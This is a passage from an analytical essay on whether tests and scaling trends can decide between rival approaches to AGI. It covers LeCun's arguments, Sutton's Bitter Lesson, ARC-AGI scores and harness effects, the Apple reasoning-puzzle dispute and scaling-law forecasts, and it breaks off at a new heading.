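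Running the same task twice helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an equally tricky two-hour task. Succeeding twice is harder if the risk falls with time, because each run starts afresh. Zhao found in METR's repeated runs that, for five leading models in an older release of the data, both runs succeeded too often for the risk to be constant or falling. But the test relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and with the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. So nobody can yet tell from these curves how well agents recover.

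The simple version of LeCun's argument fits poorly with the length of the tasks that models can now complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the time horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as about 30 seconds. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the horizon has grown nearly 5,000-fold and the risk of an unrepaired failure has fallen to about 0.03% per minute of human work. An agent writes many thousands of tokens during such a task, so if one token in every hundred were a fatal error, it would have practically no chance of finishing.

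The exact figures deserve little trust. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in early 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Very few of METR's tasks also penalize a single mistake, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, whereas an agent at work might delete the only copy of a file.

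Success also falls more slowly than constant risk predicts on shorter tasks from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under constant risk, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks. Uneven difficulty could explain this slower decline too.

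The formula is not specific to language. It would apply equally to any process that takes one step after another, including a person writing a book or a robot using a world model to predict ten moves ahead. LeCun needs a further argument that language models are worse than the person or the robot at noticing and repairing errors. That may well be true in some settings, but it is a claim about how current systems behave, and (1 − e)^n does not support it.

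### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's second argument compares a model's training data with the data a child takes in. In the keynote he put the public text on the internet at about 30 trillion tokens. At two or three bytes each, that is nearly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. About two million nerve fibres run from a child's eyes to the brain, each carrying roughly one byte a second, for a total of 2 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and has therefore also received about 10^14 bytes. (The published transcript has 60,000 hours, which is longer than four years.) LeCun concludes that no system trained on text alone will reach human-level intelligence.

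The arithmetic is fine as a rough estimate, but the conclusion depends on the premise that bytes from the eyes are worth about as much as bytes of text. Vision is extremely redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing from most of it, while the same amount of text would fill more than a hundred long books. LeCun can hardly hold that all visual data is valuable, since his own design, JEPA, discards most of the detail in its input.

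LeCun's side has a good answer to this. A system that learns by prediction needs some redundancy, because a stream without any would be random noise, with nothing to predict. A ball's motion from one moment to the next is redundant because it follows the laws of physics, which are what the child has to learn. So a byte count alone supports neither side. The dispute depends on how much of what vision teaches is missing from text, which a byte count doesn't measure.

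Children born blind weaken the argument, because they receive none of the visual data and still develop general intelligence. They touch things, move about and hear the results, so acting in the world may matter more than the volume of data. LeCun thinks babies learn a great deal from passive observation alone, since those under three months old are already learning about objects although they can barely affect anything. But those babies can see, so comparing them with blind children does not cleanly separate the effects of vision from those of action.

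Even if LeCun is right about text, developers can also train a language model on images and video, and several do. He answers that predicting pixels is hopeless, because the next frame may depend on something the current frame doesn't show, such as whether somebody is about to walk into the room. A defender of video models would say that the models only need to assign probabilities to what might happen, as language models do with words. The two sides are then arguing about which details a model should ignore, and they would have to build both kinds of model to settle it.

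### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods able to use more and more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He gives four main examples. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In Go, search and learning from self-play overtook knowledge-based methods about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods began to beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later extended their lead. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

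Sutton sees the same pattern in each case. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps at first and feels satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead.

Four cases are a small sample, and Sutton picked them as prominent examples of the lesson, so they cannot show how often it fails. A fair count would also include the general methods that people scaled up without success, which few remember. Even the chosen cases do not fully support the lesson. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. You On AI's *The Bitter Lesson* reports an objection from historians of the field that scaled systems absorbed human knowledge rather than defeating it.

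All four problems also have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a word correctly. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) asks which other problems are similar enough for the lesson to apply. Deciding which scientific question to work on, for example, has no agreed measure of success.

Sutton's explanation for the pattern is a stronger argument than the number of cases that fit it. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount. A method that can use more computation therefore gains an advantage each year over one that cannot. This should continue as long as computation gets cheaper and the method can still turn more of it into ability. The argument is a good reason to be wary of OpenCog's detailed design, but a weaker reason to be wary of Chollet's approach, because program search can also use more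 computation.

Both supporters and critics of language models cite Sutton's essay, and both have a case. Supporters see a language model as the purest example of the essay's lesson, because it combines a fairly simple network with an enormous amount of computation and has no hand-written grammar. Sutton disagrees. He ended the essay by calling for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

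They disagree over what counts as building in human knowledge. Language models don't do this if it means writing rules by hand, but they do if it also includes copying what people have written. The four cases do not settle which meaning is right. Self-play in Go supports Sutton, because the programs improved by playing rather than by studying people. But the winning systems in speech and vision learned from recordings and pictures that people had transcribed or labelled, which is closer to how language models learn.

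### The ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton (2025) build on Sutton's reading in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Those data also don't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. And when people rate a system's answers, it cannot learn a strategy better than any the raters would recognise, which limits its performance. To get past this limit, agents need to learn from their own experience, with rewards that come from the results of their actions.

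Silver and Sutton would keep some role for people in the process. If someone eats a cake and reports that it tastes good, the reward is a real consequence of the recipe, whereas a reward based on an expert's reading of the recipe is a guess about the cake. They also imagine that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. Only experiments could have led it to Newton's mechanics and later to quantum mechanics.

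A system trained on human data might still discover something that nobody has discovered. A model that has read all of chemistry and medicine might do so without a new experiment, by combining two facts when no single person knew both. Its discoveries would have some limit, but that limit could be far above what any person can do.

The point about raters is stronger, but it does not apply where language models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had proved it before, so a system that began with human data has gone beyond human knowledge.

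Silver and Sutton could fairly claim that this result supports their view. Their own example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. If practice with a checker is also what took Claude beyond its data, then they were right that experience removes the limit set by human data. But AlphaProof and Claude both began with human work, so the results support adding experience to human data and are little evidence of whether an agent could do without that data, as Silver hopes.

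Good rewards are harder to find outside mathematics and programming. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents trained by trial and error mastered closed problems, such as board games, but not open-ended ones. They suggest combining many signals from the world into the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, an agent's reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the formula would be corrected over time according to how satisfied the user is.

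This could work for fitness, where the signals arrive daily. It looks much less promising for another of their examples, a reward tied to global carbon dioxide levels, because those levels respond slowly and have many other causes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff found none of the results useful. It may take months to find out whether a test is useful, so there is little quick feedback to learn from. Silver and Sutton themselves expect slow experiments, such as drug trials, to limit the pace of AI progress. Learning from experience may remove one limit on AI, but progress beyond that limit could be very slow in some fields.

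### How rival approaches adapt

The arguments against language models work best against a pure version that never checks its output, reads only text or learns only from people. Few developers insist on the pure version. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) accepts LeCun's complaint that a model cannot take back an early error and responds with a new training method for language models, erasable reinforcement learning. Whether or not the method works, it shows why a sound objection seldom defeats a whole approach, since researchers can change the part at fault and keep the rest.

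An argument would have to cover every possible change to a rival approach to rule it out for good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more rigorous version of the argument that errors compound, but only by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for text the model cannot revise, but the paper's theorem does not cover a programming agent that can run its tests, see what failed and rewrite the faulty part.

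If an approach changes enough, critics can fairly complain that it is no longer the one they attacked. It would help to know beforehand which additions each approach's supporters would count as a concession.

The arguments are more useful as a source of experiments. Miranda proposes giving models a strict proof checker and seeing whether their success at different lengths fits LeCun's formula or a version that allows recovery from errors. Zhao's analysis implies a need for tests that measure the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. To test the argument about the four-year-old, researchers could train one model on text and another on text and video, using the same amount of computation, and compare how well they handle physical situations new to both. To test the claims in dispute over *The Bitter Lesson*, they could vary how much human data an agent starts with and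 see whether the advantage of having more fades as the agent gains experience.

Such results might not change many minds about the approaches. LeCun granted in 2024 that his formula rested on a strong assumption, but according to PPC Land, he was still telling a seminar at New York University in September 2025 that these models were doomed. He has other reasons for this view, including the argument from data and his long work on world models. His confidence evidently did not depend much on the formula, so even a perfect refutation of it would probably leave him about as sure as before.

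## Why test results rarely decide between approaches

Even when a system clearly fails a test, the failure does not by itself show that the theory behind the system is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906. A theory makes predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the theory and these assumptions together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic does not show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. This Duhem–Quine problem is a major source of underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits more than one rival theory.

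The ARC-AGI-3 games produced a clear example in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and traced the failures to the models' reasoning. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts much of the blame on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

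Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers a setting fair if every customer can use it and nobody developed it for the test. But the harness was only part of the problem, since Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

Duhem thought that when logic doesn't settle which assumption to blame, scientists use good sense to decide. This good sense is close to research taste, so a test doesn't remove the need for intuition. OpenAI could do better by changing the setting it suspected and rerunning the test. Disputes between whole approaches seldom allow such a simple check.

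### ARC-AGI and the meaning of success

Rival camps can agree on a score and still disagree about whether it is a success. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. Leaving out some weights, his formula for intelligence as learning efficiency gives a system credit on each task it can learn of

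GD / (P + E)

and averages over the tasks. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, E is the experience it needed, and GD is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the practice examples fall short of what the task requires:

GD = H(solution | practice solution) / H(solution)

H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces such a solution given the best program for the practice examples. If the solution takes 200 bits and the practice program supplies all but 50 of them, GD is 50/200, or 0.25. If the practice program already works on the new cases, GD is zero and the system gets no credit for solving them.

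Nobody can compute H in general, so the ARC puzzles only approximate this definition. The original 1,000 puzzles each had about three worked examples, and solving them required only prior knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist. Chollet called his hopes for the test "highly speculative" and compared them to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities.

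For five years the results seemed to support his doubts about language models. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, whereas a brute-force search through simple programs had reached about 20% in 2020. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much computation.

Both camps could claim this result. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to this score. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, much as the systems he favours search through programs, and he counted the score as support for program search. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei instead treated this kind of system as part of scaling. He described using reinforcement learning to train models to write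 out chains of thought as a new focus of scaling. The gain from extra computation fits his view, but the cost fits Chollet's better, since the higher score took about $4,560 of computation per puzzle and a person would have charged about $5. However, money is only a rough substitute for the efficiency in Chollet's definition, which mainly concerns knowledge and practice.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, used harder puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and in December four competing teams passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize suspects that the large models had been trained on many similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers in a grid to the right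 ARC colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This shows that Gemini had been trained on much ARC material, which is widespread online, but not that it had been trained on similar puzzles. Such training would greatly weaken Gemini's claim to intelligence under Chollet's definition, but hardly at all under a definition based on performance.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is meant to measure learning more directly by counting actions. If a good human player completes a level in h actions and the system takes a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. The best leading model scored 0.5% at launch. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under ARC Prize's standard harness with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under that harness, but 100% with a provider adapter, which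 preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people to complete its games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it acknowledges that the original Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. It calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

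Chollet's standard has stayed the same while the tests have changed, though a supporter of scaling might call the changes moving the goalposts. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each test has lasted for less time than the one before: roughly five years for the first, at most 16 months for the second and under six months for the third. That is progress by Chollet's standard, but the standard also means that no single pass can establish AGI. Brockman has stated no threshold, so he can announce AGI after any pass.

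Some critics reject the definition altogether. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning efficiently accounts for everything people mean by intelligence. Aguilera Briones warns that the tests may measure only a talent for one class of puzzle. Chollet could easily answer the first objection, since he never claimed that his definition was the only correct one. The second is harder to answer, because he admitted in 2019 that nobody had established whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

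### Failures blamed on the test

The best-known negative result of 2025 came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

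The reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero on the hard ones. As they approached that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Marcus wrote about the paper under the headline *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke, and some of its calculations were wrong, but it identified two doubtful auxiliary assumptions: that the models had room to write out their answers, and that all of the puzzles had solutions. In one puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river under rules about who could be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the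 puzzle is impossible, yet the Apple team had marked the models as failing.

The objection about the river puzzle is correct, but the one about output length is only partly so. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for fifteen disks would take over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. But ten disks would take only about 10,000, well within the models' limit of 64,000 or more, and they were already failing at that size. Those failures could still come from occasional errors in single moves. A model that gets each move wrong with a probability of 0.1%, and never corrects its mistakes, will complete all 1,023 moves correctly only 36% of the time.

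Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks. A supporter of scaling would say this shows that the models understood the puzzle. A critic would answer that such programs are common in the training data, and that the Apple team was testing whether models can carry out a procedure, which is a different ability from remembering one.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., July 2025) distinguished between the explanations. Models solved the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer mattered much less. They still had trouble at around eight disks, so that failure was at least partly a real weakness. The river-crossing failure came from the test, because the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions.

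Even the real weakness is little help in judging which approach will reach AGI. Supporters of scaling expect later models to do better, but the approach does not imply that a particular model from 2025 should solve the puzzle with ten disks. Duhem was writing about physics, where a theory and its auxiliary assumptions usually imply a definite number. An approach to AGI implies something much vaguer, so its supporters often don't have to explain away a bad result.

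### Designs whose parts may not work alone

Goertzel's 2014 survey of the field offers a reason why a good design might score badly until it is nearly complete. In his view, the parts of a mind help one another when they get stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy. For instance, a logical reasoner faces far too many possible deductions, and a memory for patterns can suggest which ones to try. In his simplified example, human-level intelligence needs ten components. A system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly do anything.

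If a design needed ten components and each missing one cut performance to a third, a system with eight would reach 11% of full performance and a system with six about 1%. Anyone judging by early scores would probably abandon the design before it was complete. Effects of this size do occur. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, restoring Sol's memory of its own reasoning and condensing its old messages nearly tripled its score.

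However, a hopeless design with six of its ten components would also score about 1%. Synergy could explain the poor results of any unfinished architecture as well as it explains OpenCog's. Language models are also evidence against a strong version of the idea, since they were useful long before they were complete by anyone's standard, and their range grew without researchers adding a separate part for each ability. Goertzel could reply that they are not AGI yet and may lack the components that matter most.

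Some early tests can still count against a design that relies on synergy. If two components help each other, adding both should improve performance by more than the sum of what each adds alone. Researchers can check this with just those two components, long before all ten are ready.

A combination of two systems can outscore each of them just because they solve different puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a symbolic system, without a neural network, that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, higher than either system alone. To show synergy, the symbolic system would have to help the neural one solve puzzles that neither could solve alone.

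Another early test would be to build a small version of the whole design. A mouse's brain has most of the main parts of a human brain and copes with a wide variety of situations, so a small but complete artificial mind should also handle some variety. If it didn't, OpenCog's supporters could still blame the hardware, but they could no longer blame a missing part.

### Credit for hybrid systems

When a hybrid system succeeds, several camps can claim the success. Claude Code is one example, and AI-assisted mathematics is the most important. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it is about as explicit and symbolic as software can be.

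DeepMind's AlphaProof combines such a checker, Lean, with neural networks. A language model translated ordinary mathematical problems into Lean's formal language. A second network generated possible proof steps, Lean checked them, and reinforcement learning made the network more likely to generate steps like those that had led to accepted proofs.

Language models also produced the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026, the second with a mathematician's help. Outsiders know much less about how these models were trained, including how much of that training used a checker, which is the detail that matters most to the dispute over credit.

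Marcus had already cited earlier hybrids as support for his position. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he argued that leading models had improved partly because they could write and run code, a symbolic tool. The same argument applies to a proof checker. Without one, a mathematician might have to spend months looking for a gap in a long machine-written proof.

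Supporters of scaling can reply that mathematicians had used Lean, which dates from 2013, for years without proving the Riemann hypothesis, and that the network was the new element. They can also point to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AlphaProof and a companion geometry program reached silver-medal standard in 2024 using formal proofs. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard while writing in ordinary language, with no checker to correct them. So a model can do without a checker during the contest, although practice with one may have helped it beforehand, as Silver and Sutton would expect.

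Both sides may be right that their ingredient was necessary. If so, it makes no sense to ask how much credit each ingredient deserves. ARC Prize's results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate this difficulty.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain from adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning set to none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Reasoning set to maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
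| Gain from reasoning | 27.5 points | 1.9 points | |

Reasoning adds 27.5 points with one harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, so someone who tested it only with the adapter would think it hardly mattered. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to people comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. But the title overstates the harness's role. Sol had essentially the same help as Astra when it scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played, so most of the remaining gap to 99.9% must come from the model.

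ARC Prize found that Astra played by turning each game into a compact model of objects and rules, written in its own shorthand. One note reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". LeCun could call this a world model, Chollet could call it symbolic, and Amodei could say that a language model produced it without anyone designing the notation.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that nothing in the design of a neural network makes it reason systematically, so researchers need added techniques to produce this ability. It cited models' persistent trouble with ARC puzzles as support. Much of that support has since disappeared, but the claim could survive if Astra's notes count as an added technique. The underlying dispute is whether developers have to build symbols in or a trained network will invent them when they are useful.

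A result from July 2026 suggests that both can happen. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made language models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against earlier play, and use it to plan. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99% on the public set, with help from Fable 5 on the hardest games. The result suited the neurosymbolic camp, because people had supplied the structure. Within about two months, Astra did as well on the harder games without a harness that told it to write programs. If this keeps happening, the first successful systems will often rely on structure supplied by people, as Marcus expects, and systems with less of it will then replace them, as Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* predicts.

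### The bias towards tasks that are easy to check

Mathematics and puzzle games are also unrepresentative because a computer can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Similarly, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right.

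Benchmark designers need answers they can mark, so they tend to choose verifiable tasks, which are also the easiest to train models on with reinforcement learning. Performance therefore rises fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure, and slower progress elsewhere is easy to miss. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of such work, so the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not show whether Astra meets that definition.

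The bias also skews comparisons between approaches, in favour of any method that can practise on tasks with checkable answers. A system that was unusually good at noticing which question matters, or at learning from a conversation, might look mediocre on most current benchmarks. The less successful camps can fairly complain about this, but their complaint is not evidence that any of them has such a system.

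### More informative tests

A result can favour one approach over another only to the extent that the approaches led people to expect different results. A likelihood ratio measures this difference, and it is easier to trust if both sides stated their predictions in advance. Solving ARC was a poor test in this respect. Chollet thought a system would solve it through program search, and Amodei's side could expect one to solve it through scale, so success by a system that arguably used both methods satisfied both sides.

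The auxiliary assumptions need tests of their own. The Apple team could have run a solver on every river crossing before giving any of them to a model. ARC Prize similarly tests its games on people, and keeps a game only if at least two of the ten who try it complete every level at first sight. It also now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them, so readers are less likely to blame a model for a low score caused by the test setup.

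The tasks should also be unlike anything the developers could have prepared for. Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 to 30.2%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common elements before making its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type. Two games are weak evidence, but this kind of comparison can distinguish a general improvement from a narrow one.

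To settle disputes over which part of a system deserves credit for a result, experimenters would have to change one part at a time. For mathematics, they could train the same network twice with the same amount of computation, once with a proof checker and once with only other models judging its proofs, and then test each version on new problems with and without a checker. Marcus should expect the versions without a checker to fall further behind as proofs get longer. If they did not, the checker, which is the symbolic part, would seem helpful but not necessary. The experiment would be expensive, and the companies that could afford it have little commercial reason to remove a part that works.

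Tests of how quickly a system learns may be the best way to decide between the approaches. In 2019 Chollet suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples of a task and get feedback on each answer until it was reliably right, then scoring it by how much feedback it had needed. Experimenters could extend this to fifty games that share some hidden rules, all invented after the developers had frozen the model. Sutton should expect a frozen model to benefit less and less from earlier games as the record of them outgrows what it can read at once, and a system that keeps learning to need fewer actions each time. Supporters of scaling should expect notes and summaries to make up for the frozen model's limited reading capacity. If the model did badly, they would probably blame the notes, so the experimenters should let them build the best note-taking system they can before the first game.

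## What a steady trend does and does not predict

Scaling is the only approach to AGI with a long run of results forecast in advance, which is much harder to dismiss than a single test result. Before spending the money to train a language model, researchers can estimate how well it will predict text.

They do this with a scaling law, which relates a model's error to the computation that went into training it:

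L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

L is the loss, the average error per token on text that the developers held back from training. C is the amount of computation. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because even a perfect model could not predict every token with certainty. The constant a sets how far above L∞ the loss starts, and b sets how quickly the loss approaches L∞ as computation increases.

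Suppose, using invented numbers, that the floor is 1.7, a is 1 and b is 0.1, with C counted in multiples of a small first run. The first run has a loss of 2.700, a run ten times as large has 2.494, and one a hundred times as large has 2.331. The two improvements are 0.206 and 0.163, so the second is 79% of the first. If the law holds, the next tenfold increase should reduce the loss by 79% of 0.163, or about 0.130, to 2.201. The three smaller runs therefore give a definite prediction about a larger one. However, halving the gap between the loss and the floor takes about 1,000 times as much computation with these numbers.

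### Forecasts that could have failed

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, published the best-known version of the law with Amodei and others in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, the amount of text and computation, in some cases over more than a ten-million-fold range. They advised developers to use most of any extra computation to train larger models. For ten times as much computation, they recommended about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text.

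That advice was wrong. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computation. The 2020 team had estimated the results of short training runs partly from readings taken midway through long ones, which made the short runs look worse than they were. The new analysis implied that DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The team then used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

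OpenAI made the most striking forecast. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, shortly after the main training run began, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code. It based the prediction on runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

These were real predictions because the researchers made them before they knew the results, and ordinary outcomes could have proved them wrong. The Chinchilla prediction was riskier, since most developers were then building ever larger models. OpenAI published its forecast only after it had succeeded, so outsiders can't know whether other forecasts failed. Still, no supporter of world models or cognitive architectures has made such a precise forecast about their own systems.

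The step from these forecasts to AGI is much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that AGI by 2027 required "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines", a phrase that Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes to attack it. The argument is that loss has fallen predictably as computation has increased, that it will go on falling, that lower loss brings new abilities, and that those abilities will add up to general intelligence. The forecasts directly support only the first of these claims, about how loss has fallen so far.

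### Whether loss will keep falling

A curve can fit every run so far and still predict later runs badly. Suppose a curve with no floor exactly matched the first and third of the three invented runs above. It would miss the middle run by only 0.015, which is easy to mistake for noise. But for a run 100 million times the size of the first, it would predict a loss of 1.50 when the true figure was 1.86.

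In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that nobody knows where the real floor on loss is. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. That may be true, but it also means that a flattening loss curve would not count against scaling.

Developers may run out of text before the floor matters. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At that ratio, LeCun's estimate of 30 trillion tokens of public text would suit a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations,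 so a run a few times larger than that would use up all the public text. Developers can repeat text, buy private collections, generate artificial data or add video. Any of these might work, but a curve fitted to fresh human text does not guarantee that they will.

The same figure for the Claude models is also good news for scaling. Outsiders had assumed the models took far more computation, and Faisal attributes the difference to better algorithms. In the formula, a better algorithm usually lowers a, and with b at 0.1, lowering a by 20% reduces loss as much as using about nine times as much computation. So falling loss depends on new ideas as well as on the cheaper computation that Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* emphasises, and no scaling law predicts when those ideas will come.

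Trends over time are less reliable than scaling laws, partly because the rate of change can shift. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. The shift doesn't violate the scaling law, which relates loss to computation rather than dates, but anyone who extended the trend in 2025 would have badly underestimated the later fall.

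OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only in small part to AI doing the research. A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), gives a similar account, in which OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem and got the gains from two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the slow period was not evidence that scaling had stopped working, and the fast one may not last. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement.

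### The dispute over perplexity

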